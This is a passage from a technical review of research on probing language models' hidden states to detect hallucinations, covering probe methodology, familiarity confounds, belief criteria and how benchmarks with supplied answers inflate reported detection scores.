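If every text produces different states, the states contain as much information as the text, since an ideal decoder could recover the text from them. Pimentel and colleagues applied this reasoning to BERT, a language model from 2018, and concluded that its states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

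The same holds for hallucinations. A given model computes its hidden states from the prompt and the answer so far, so they can't contain more information about whether "Sydney" is false than the words do. An ideal reader who knows geography could judge the answer from the words alone. But the model's layers may make this information easier to extract by turning a hard question about the world into one that a weighted sum can answer. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found must be information made easier to extract in this way. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to measure, but note that it is hard to define.

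*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes evaluating a probe by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count reflects both the probe's errors and its complexity, so a probe that memorises thousands of separate cases needs more bits than one that finds a simple regularity.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising a great deal. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation. This doubt seems right, since a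 state that identifies a word is enough to determine any label assigned to that word.

The dispute matters less for detection than for explanation. Someone who only wants to catch false answers can use whichever probe works best on new data. For claims about the model, a linear probe has the advantage that whatever it can read is in a form the next layer could read too, since attention heads and feed-forward blocks also begin by multiplying a state by a learned matrix. Neither selectivity nor mutual information measures whether the next layer does read it.

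### When the model's scores already contain the answer

Probes sometimes find the right answer on questions that the model gets wrong. This doesn't imply that the model "knew" the answer but failed to output it, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show with a small counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

Let $Z$ be the right answer, $R$ the model's final hidden state, $S$ its scores (logits) for the candidate answers, and $\hat{Z}$ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and $\hat{Z}$ from $S$, so the data-processing inequality implies that

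$$H(Z \mid \hat{Z}) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R)$$

An ideal decoder can be no more certain of the right answer from the model's scores than from its internal state, and no more certain from the final choice than from the scores. Suppose the right answer, $Z$, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The state equals $Z$, and the model's scores for the two answers are $S = (0, Z - 2)$.

| Right answer | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice |
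|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0, correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0, wrong |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer for all of those errors. But the score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so a decoder that reads the scores is also right every time. In the notation above, $H(Z \mid R)$ and $H(Z \mid S)$ are both 0, while $H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$ is 1 bit, so the information is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

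A fair test of whether information is lost before the output compares a decoder trained on the model's internal state with one trained on its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran such a test on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Each prompt contained six names paired with tasks, some distracting text, and a question about which task went with one of the names. On 193 errors from the last training checkpoint, the decoder trained on the final state had no detectable advantage. The difference in average penalty was −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162), slightly in favour of the scores.

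That is weak evidence that nothing was lost. The two decoders identified the right task on only 14% and 18% of these errors, about chance for the six listed tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. In a separate experiment, six models tracked a variable through Python programs. Probes recovered the right value in many cases where the model answered wrongly, but they did not beat the model's own logits in any of the six models.

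The counterexample applies to much of the evidence for hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat untrained scores based on token probabilities, but a decoder trained on all the logits might have beaten them too.

### A probe for familiarity

Even a probe that passes these tests may read the wrong property. Take 1,000 answers, half of them correct, where most errors concern subjects that the model rarely met in training:

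| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a probe detects only whether the subject is familiar to the model, and flags every answer about an unfamiliar one. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 450 wrong ones and passes 450 right ones, so it is 90% accurate. Its AUROC is also 0.90 if ties count as half. A researcher who labelled the answers true or false would naturally call it a hallucination detector.

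Among the 500 familiar subjects, though, the probe passes every answer. It misses all 50 errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. The failure is easy to overlook from accuracy alone, which is still 90% because the other 450 answers are correct. "Sydney" would be one of the missed errors, since Australia is a familiar subject. These may also be the errors that matter most, because people have more reason to trust a model on familiar subjects.

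A control task wouldn't reveal the problem. The hidden states in this example do encode familiarity, and the probe isn't memorising, so its selectivity would be high. Testing on fresh answers from the same source wouldn't reveal it either, because they would have the same imbalance. The problem shows up only when researchers change the mixture of answers. With 250 answers in each of the four cells, the same probe would be right half the time.

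The imbalance is realistic. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models answer more accurately about popular subjects, and an experiment by Cheang and colleagues in which internal states reflected whether a model was recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer was true. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, found that models learn to recognise a subject long before they learn reliable facts about it. A model at that stage would recognise many subjects but still get facts about them wrong.

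Researchers have to guess which correlates to test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests three. In its datasets, true statements tend to be ones to which the model assigns low probability, that contradict the beliefs of a character it is playing, or that go against its instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applies its probes to responses that stated no answer and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished which instruction had come before the response. Passing any such test rules out only one correlate.

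### Predicting the state from the property

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with correlates by running the prediction backwards. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that takes features a person can understand, such as grammatical category and word meaning, and tries to reconstruct the hidden state from them. It reports the share of the variation in the states that it fails to account for:

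$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{total sum of squares}} = 1 - R^2$$

In this formula, $R^2$ is the usual measure of fit in a regression. The researchers then remove one feature, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If two features overlap completely, removing one does not change the fit, because the other provides the same information.

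The results can differ sharply from those of ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing the phonetic features worsened the reconstruction more than removing the speaker's identity did. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, probes could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, although phonetic features accounted for almost none of the variation there. In BERT, removing grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even with word meanings still in the regression, so the model encodes grammatical information that word meanings don't account for.

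In the familiarity example, the regression would include the subject's familiarity and the answer's correctness. If removing correctness didn't change the fit, the states would contain nothing about it, at least in linear form, beyond what familiarity explains. Shen and colleagues don't test hallucinations. Their method controls only for features that someone thought to include, and it can make features with more dimensions look more important. A feature that explains little of the variation may also matter a great deal to the output. The method is observational, as they acknowledge, so it can't show that the model uses any of these features.

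### When a state counts as a belief

Probing papers often say that a model "knows" or "believes" something it doesn't state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), proposes four criteria for judging whether such language is justified. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. Most probes are trained on this criterion, but it is too easy to meet by accident, because on any usable dataset "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners". In earlier work, the same two philosophers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a dataset that had contained no negations, and the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes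 on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. A probe that scores "Paris is in France" as true should score its negation as false, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change its score. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. But coherence isn't enough to show that a probe decodes a model's beliefs, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent. *Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical demand that may change as decoding methods improve.

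*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. In their example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the state guided its advice. They admit that such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief can affect behaviour in many ways depending on the model's goal.

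Coherence and uniformity help check whether a probe tracks truth or only a correlate of it. The familiarity probe would fail on coherence, because it would score "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its negation about the same, since both concern the same subject. The criteria come from an account of belief, so it isn't surprising that none of them covers the mechanism behind an error.

The criteria also show that reading a model's beliefs is a different aim from detecting its hallucinations. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only where the model should know the answer, which allows for false beliefs elsewhere. If a model had absorbed the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital, a perfect belief probe would classify that answer as believed, while a perfect hallucination detector would flag it as false. A belief probe could catch answers that contradict what the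 model represents as true, but it would miss false answers that the model believes.

### Why no probe can capture truth in general

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no truth probe can be right about every English sentence. It adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. The paper's example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores this sentence false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to every probe because English can describe any probe in this way.

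Jansma tried this on a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. A probe trained on 120 sentences correctly classified 94% of 36 new ones, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic. On sentences like the one above, its scores were scattered, with no evident pattern. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem.

Degrees of truth help only a little with the liar paradox. If truth runs from 0 to 1 and negation turns $x$ into $1 - x$, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have a score of 0.5, the solution to $x = 1 - x$. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" is still paradoxical, because a score below 0.5 would make it true and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false.

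The argument is sound, but it only rules out a probe that is right about every possible sentence, including sentences about the probe itself. A probe could still be right about ordinary facts, such as every capital city, drug target or interest rate, for all the argument shows. The argument also doesn't depend on hidden states. Someone could write the same kind of sentence about a judge model or a fact-checking website, so it gives no reason to prefer external checks.

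## How accurately probes detect hallucinations, and how much benchmarks inflate the result

Published AUROCs for hallucination probes range from about 0.5 to 1.0. Much of this spread seems to depend on who wrote the answers. In some experiments, a model answers freely and researchers label what it wrote. In others, the benchmark supplies a correct and a false answer to each question, and the model only reads them while researchers record its hidden states. Most of the highest scores come from experiments with supplied answers, but in practice a hallucination detector has to judge answers the model wrote itself.

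### True and false statements

Early work tested probes on text supplied to the model. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to label statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. Using the best of five layers, SAPLMA averaged 83% accuracy with Llama 2 and 71% with OPT, an older open model.

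Azaria and Mitchell built most of their 6,084 statements from tables. For example, one true statement gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and the matching false one gives 34, taken from another row chosen at random. They trained the classifier on five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth, so its accuracy couldn't come from memorising facts about the test topic. The same kind of classifier was only 54% accurate on BERT's representations of the sentences, which is some evidence that the wording alone didn't reveal which statements were true.

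Random substitution produces odd falsehoods, though. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and got close to the original numbers, but objected to statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would hardly ever write. They proposed choosing false values that the model is likely to produce and leaving out facts that it doesn't appear to have learned. They report that getting probes to generalise to text written by the model remains difficult.

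There were already signs of this in the original experiment. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT continue from true statements, and human judges checked the sentences it wrote, which left 245 for the test. The classifier got 64% of them right at its best layer, with an AUROC of 0.76. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased the accuracy to 71%, so the ordering of the scores carried over better than their scale. The best layer also changed, from the 20th of OPT's 32 layers on supplied statements to the 28th on OPT's own sentences. The 16th layer's AUROC on OPT's sentences was only 0.66.

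### Where in an answer the signal is strongest

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studied free-form answers, using four models and ten datasets. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the prompt or of the answer. In a reply such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city on the east coast", the last token comes several words after the mistake. Orgad and colleagues instead read the "exact answer" tokens, the ones that determine whether the answer is correct, which in this example are those for "Sydney".

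The table gives some of their AUROCs for two chat models. The first row is a baseline that takes the lowest output score among the exact answer tokens, and the other rows are linear probes.

| What the detector reads | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
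| Hidden state at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hidden state at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Choosing the right token matters a great deal for Mistral. For Llama on TriviaQA, it adds only 0.02 over using the last token, and the probe beats the output scores by only 0.04. The method also needs a way to find the exact answer in a long reply. Orgad and colleagues prompted a language model to do this, which reduces the computational savings that make probes attractive.

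They then sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. They used separate probes to recognise each category from the hidden states of a single answer. Across the four models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Repeated sampling also misses these consistent mistakes, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that probes will catch them instead.

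In the study's best-known experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the error probe to pick the most promising of the 30 samples. For Mistral on TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, mainly those where the model had no settled preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still generate a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues later measured the same phenomenon as hidden knowledge. The same caution applies here, because the probe was trained on labeled answers and the rules it beat (taking the most likely answer, the most common one or a random one) were not.

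### One direction and an AUROC of 0.952

Some of the highest scores of 2026 come from experiments with supplied answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets that pair a factual example with a hallucinated one. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952. None of twelve more elaborate designs did better, and a small neural network came within 0.002 of the regression's score on every combination of model and dataset.

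To find out why such a simple probe works, they calculated the average hidden state of the hallucinated examples, $\mu_1$, and of the factual ones, $\mu_0$. The difference between them,

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

is the "mean shift" of the title. They then limited what a classifier could use:

| What the classifier can use | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the position along $\delta$ | 0.834 |
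| $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| The whole hidden state, with no penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| The whole hidden state, with the penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except $\delta$ | 0.499 |

The last row looks like the most striking result, since removing one direction out of roughly 4,000 reduces detection to guessing. But this would happen with any property and any dataset. Suppose training starts with all the weights at zero, so that every answer gets the same score $p$, equal to the share of hallucinations. Each answer then pushes the weights by $(y - p)h$, as in any logistic regression, and the pushes add up to

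$$\sum_i (y_i - p)\,h_i = n_1(\mu_1 - \mu)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of hallucinated answers and $\mu$ is the average state of all the answers. Removing $\delta$ makes the two groups' averages equal, so $\mu_1 = \mu$ and the total push is zero. The penalty that logistic regression minimises has no other low points to find, so the weights stay at zero and the probe can't separate anything. A score of 0.499 is therefore what the mathematics predicts for a linear probe, and it reveals nothing particular about hallucinations.

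The first row is more informative. Position along $\delta$ alone accounts for about three-quarters of the full probe's advantage over guessing. Most of the rest seems to come from taking account of how the hidden states vary within each group. If $\Sigma$ describes that variation, the classical way to separate two groups is to use the direction

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

which gives less weight to differences along directions where both groups vary a lot anyway. With a stabilised estimate of $\Sigma$, this method scored 0.920. The signal in these datasets is therefore close to linear, which is a good reason to doubt that complicated detectors are worth the trouble there.

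Lee and colleagues say that this describes only supplied pairs, and they ran a small test on answers the model generated itself. Qwen2.5-7B answered the 817 TruthfulQA questions, giving 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. A probe scored 0.943 on the supplied pairs, but the mean-shift direction from those pairs had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. The direction that separated Qwen's own factual and hallucinated answers was almost perpendicular to the direction from the pairs, with a cosine of −0.095.

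Probes may still work on Qwen's own answers, because the pilot reused a direction taken from the pairs and didn't train a new probe. But the 0.943 can't be used to predict how well the same detector would perform in use. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier still had an AUROC of 0.76 after a similar change of test data, so performance doesn't always fall to chance.

### Near-perfect scores on small models

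*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports even higher scores. "Quantized" means the model's learned numbers are stored at lower precision, here 4 bits each, so that it fits on a cheap graphics card. Linear probes on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval and 0.998 to 1.000 on a synthetic set. Methods based on repeated sampling never exceeded an AUROC of 0.541.

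Each dataset had at most 400 items, with a fifth used for testing, so a typical score is based on about 80 answers. Aiersilan also reports the best layer for each combination. The synthetic set draws on only 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, but contains 200 true items, so facts must repeat. Aiersilan split the items by class and not by fact, which would put some facts in both the training and the test data, so a perfect score on this set isn't surprising.

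The comparison with sampling is unfair, as Aiersilan acknowledges. Suppose the benchmark supplies "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to the same question. A probe reads a different hidden state for each, but a sampling method uses only the model's own new answers. It therefore gives both items the same score, apart from random variation, so its AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Semantic entropy, a sampling method, did far better in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, where models wrote their own answers.

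### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether activations add any information about a model's own answers when the output gives no sign of doubt. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings from two datasets. An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. In FinQA, the larger dataset, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

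The probe read the average hidden state over the whole answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model that Wang had fixed in advance. The baselines were token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer, taken singly or combined by a trained classifier. These are the AUROCs among confident FinQA answers:

| Model | Best single output signal | Trained combination of output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
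|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

This is better evidence for probes than a score of 0.99 on supplied pairs, because the models made these errors themselves and repeated them every time, and their token probabilities barely reflected them. The baseline in the third column learned from the same labels as the probe, which answers part of the objection to the hidden-knowledge experiments. The probe's advantage was largest for sign errors and for answers where the model had found the right figures but calculated wrongly. This is evidence against the suggestion that internal methods work for facts and fail for calculation.

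Wang also tested how much of a probe's score depends on the model being trained. In a pilot, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen still reached 0.625, because its activations reflect surface features of the text. Wang therefore uses about 0.63 as the baseline, and Llama's 0.701 looks fairly modest against it. The baseline is only a rough guide for confident answers, because the pilot covered all answers and used only Qwen. Splitting questions about the same document between training and test data raised AUROCs by up to 0.03, so Wang kept all questions about a document in the same set.

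The probe's advantage was less clear in other comparisons. The second dataset, TAT-QA, had only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and two of the probe's three leads over the best output signal could have been due to chance. Across all FinQA answers from Llama, agreement among the eight samples was a better detector than the probe (0.820 against 0.764). None of the baselines analysed the text of the answer or the reasoning, so some of what the probe detected may have been visible in that text.

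### A detector that sees only the text

A large comparison published in May 2026 added the missing baseline, a simple detector that compares pieces of text and never reads the model's internal states. The comparison covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets. On HaluEval, the simple detector had an AUROC of 0.98.

The way HaluEval was built explains how that is possible. *HaluEval* (2023) describes using ChatGPT to generate false answers and then select the most plausible and difficult ones. *UHGEval* (2023), a Chinese benchmark, quotes one of the instructions, which tells the model to misunderstand the question's context and intention. HaluEval then places these answers alongside genuine ones. The answers labeled "hallucinated" were therefore produced differently from the genuine ones, and the difference may show in their length, phrasing or level of detail.

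Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Canberra" and the generated false answer is "Sydney is the capital city of Australia". If most pairs look like this, a program that flags full sentences as false will score very well without using any geography. According to the May comparison, four of its six datasets also reveal the label more directly, by including the correct answer in the text that the model reads. A program can then classify an answer by how closely it matches the rest of the input, since "Canberra" will match better than "Sydney".

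Three years earlier, UHGEval had asked more generally whether deliberately produced errors resemble the mistakes a model makes when answering users. To avoid this problem, it let models write freely and kept the passages where they hallucinated.

Aiersilan's results also suggest that benchmarks inflate probe accuracy. On HaluEval, the average spread of attention at the last token in the model's first layer was enough alone to separate true from false answers with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941. The first layer has access to little more than the tokens and their positions. Aiersilan interprets the result as attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. That may be right, but it is close to saying that the answer's words match the passage, which a text comparison can also detect.

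A high text-only score means that a probe's accuracy on the same data is not evidence that it detects falsehood in some deeper way, because a shallow method works there too. The probe might still detect falsehood that way, rather than rely on the same clues as the shallow method. The researchers then took one of their own probes, which reads changes between the hidden states of several layers, and reran it on HaluEval with answers the model wrote itself. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

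### What is left after the text-only control

The researchers ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B. The table compares the text-only detector with two trained probes and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers sampled for the same prompt. SAPLMA in the table is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

| Dataset | Text only | SAPLMA | Layer-change probe | SelfCheckGPT |
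|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu (medical) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The probes succeed most clearly on HaluBench, where they beat the text-only detector by 0.14. The result also holds across models, with both probes averaging 0.88 over all twelve. On TruthfulQA, the probes lead by only 0.04 to 0.06, and under the researchers' own rule, a lead below 0.05 may be an artefact.

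HaluBench probably tests probes on supplied answers, although the comparison classifies it as a dataset of freely generated ones. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), each HaluBench entry comes with a passage, a question, a ready-made answer and a label of PASS or FAIL. A probe trained on HaluEval also did better on HaluBench, at 0.725, than on any other dataset, including HaluEval itself, which suggests that the two have something in common. If the models had written the answers, the 0.91 on HaluBench would be the best evidence in the comparison that probes work in realistic conditions. If they only read them, the lead over the text-only detector is still useful evidence, but only about reading supplied answers.

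RAGTruth, where answers should follow a supplied document, gave the worst results. The researchers conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their detailed results include two exceptions. One probe scored 0.39, and a method based on how much activations vary scored 0.78, which would be the best result on the dataset by a wide margin. They don't explain why they left the 0.78 out of their conclusion. The same method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where it ranked most hallucinations below correct answers. They attribute that to popular myths, which models repeat confidently and with little variation. A signal that reverses between datasets is still informative, but it would be hard to use without labels from the new dataset.

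It is also unclear what the low RAGTruth scores measure. The dataset's labels were made for existing responses and wouldn't apply to new answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers say the scores are low because there was no answer text to exploit. If the probes had no answer to read, they were only predicting errors from the prompt.

The study also has more routine limits. Some datasets had only about 500 examples, and all twelve models ran in 4-bit form. The study tested all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the other eleven models with four methods on two datasets. The reported numbers also don't always agree. For example, the layer-change probe's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check.

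A more serious doubt is that some of the near-chance results may come from how the researchers implemented or trained the methods. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval, which is very strange if the text alone is enough for 0.98, since a model's hidden states depend on the text and a probe should be able to pick up at least some of the same clues. Lee and colleagues got 0.93 from their version of SAPLMA on HaluEval's dialogues, and Aiersilan got 0.998 from a linear probe on its questions. Similarly, HaloScope scored 0.51 on TruthfulQA in this comparison but 0.793 in Song and colleagues' experiments with a different model.

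The comparison's claim that a text-only detector can match the best probes on HaluEval is convincing, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone implemented the other methods. Its other main claim, that most established detectors barely work under controlled conditions, needs an independent repeat.

### Supplied and freely written answers compared

The table sorts the main results by who wrote the answers.

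| Work | Who wrote the answers | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The benchmark | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Aiersilan | The benchmark | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Azaria and Mitchell, second test | The probed model | 0.76 |
| Orgad and colleagues, on TriviaQA and maths | The probed model | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, linear probes | The probed model | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| Wang, all answers | The probed model | 0.73 to 0.79 |

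The scores in the first two rows show that a model's hidden states differ when it reads the true and false texts in a benchmark. They don't show how often a probe would catch the model's own mistakes. A supplied false answer is often one the model would never have given, whereas its own mistake was a continuation to which it assigned a high probability. A probe on supplied answers might therefore be partly detecting how improbable the text is to the model. Improbability can't fully explain the scores, however, because a detector based on the probability of the text averaged only 0.533 on Lee and colleagues' pairs.

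Probes can also score high on answers that a model wrote freely. Orgad and colleagues reached 0.95 on maths, and Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector did nearly as well on TriviaQA. But the rows in the table differ in models, datasets and labelling rules as well as in who wrote the answers, so they don't isolate the effect of supplied answers. The two cleanest tests changed the answers but kept the dataset, and scores fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval and from 0.943 to 0.477 on TruthfulQA. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because new answers need new labels, which may contain more errors, and the TruthfulQA test reused an old direction.

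Mrykhin and Malykh's results give a good idea of how well probes ordinarily perform. They trained linear probes on three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets covering trivia, school maths and medical exam questions. Eight of the nine AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.82, and the ninth, for the smallest model on medical questions, was 0.51. Their own method, which adds a few trained vectors to the model's input, raised the best score to 0.88.

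All of these studies except Azaria and Mitchell's trained and tested their probes on the same kind of question. Performance usually drops when the questions change. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe for Gemma 3 on two of their datasets and tested it on the third, it scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57, depending on which dataset they left out. Wang's probe scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower when it was trained on one financial dataset and tested on the other, and it often fell behind the output signals it had beaten. Lee and colleagues found that the mean-shift directions of their three datasets were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.12. HaluProbe's features similarly failed to transfer between summaries and factual questions.

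Orgad and colleagues tested transfer most widely, across all ten of their datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer. They counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for signals that reverse, and a detector that used only the model's output scores did about as well in most cases. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. An equally simple explanation is that each probe learned whatever correlated with errors in its own dataset.

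Transfer between models was more successful. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a probe on each Qwen3 model's own answers, then applied it while that model read TriviaQA answers written by the others. The largest model usually gave the best detector, even for answers from smaller models or from Gemma. The reading model's size seemed to matter more than whether it had written the answer. If so, much of what these probes use is information that any capable model can compute from a question and its answer, and it need not reflect how the error arose.

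## Whether the signal tracks truth or something that usually goes with it

When a model writes its own answers, a probe can't rely on how a benchmark's false answers were produced. It may still succeed by detecting something that usually goes with falsehood, such as an unfamiliar subject or an answer that the model would reject if asked. To test for this, researchers have collected cases where the usual association fails, such as false answers about famous people and correct answers that the model rejects.

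### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama's name often appears alongside Chicago in text, so the error comes from something the model learned about him. If the prompt instead names Brenda Johnston, and the model has learned nothing about her, it may write "Portland" simply because that is a plausible city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the Obama error an associated hallucination and the Johnston error an unassociated one. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would presumably also be an associated hallucination.

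The researchers expected hidden states to reveal unassociated errors but not associated ones, because a model produces associated errors through the same kind of recall as correct answers. They give "Obama studied in Chicago" as an example of a correct answer from the same association, but this is also false, since he taught law there and did not study there.

The Obama case is an illustration. The experiment used 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each was an unfinished sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Cheang and colleagues avoided questions about places because a city, a state and a country can all be correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each prompt with their most likely tokens. Software compared each answer with the database, and another language model judged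 the answers that didn't match directly.

To sort the false answers, the researchers ran each prompt again but blocked attention to the person's name, which cut the prediction off from the model's information about that person. They measured how far this shifted the probabilities of the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after blocking, and $m$ is their average, then

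$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing. In a made-up case with two possible answers, if blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.30, the divergence is 0.13. If it lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.50 to 0.45, the divergence is about 0.001. A false answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its false answers were associated.

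Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, with 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
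| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's last-token probe showed the same drop, from 0.92 to 0.63. Repeated sampling didn't help much either. In a smaller test with five answers per prompt, agreement among LLaMA's answers had an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

Associated errors were more common in answers about popular people. For the people with the fewest page views, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For those with the most page views, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Unassociated errors still outnumbered associated ones for famous people, but a detector that relied on familiarity would miss a substantial minority of the mistakes about them.

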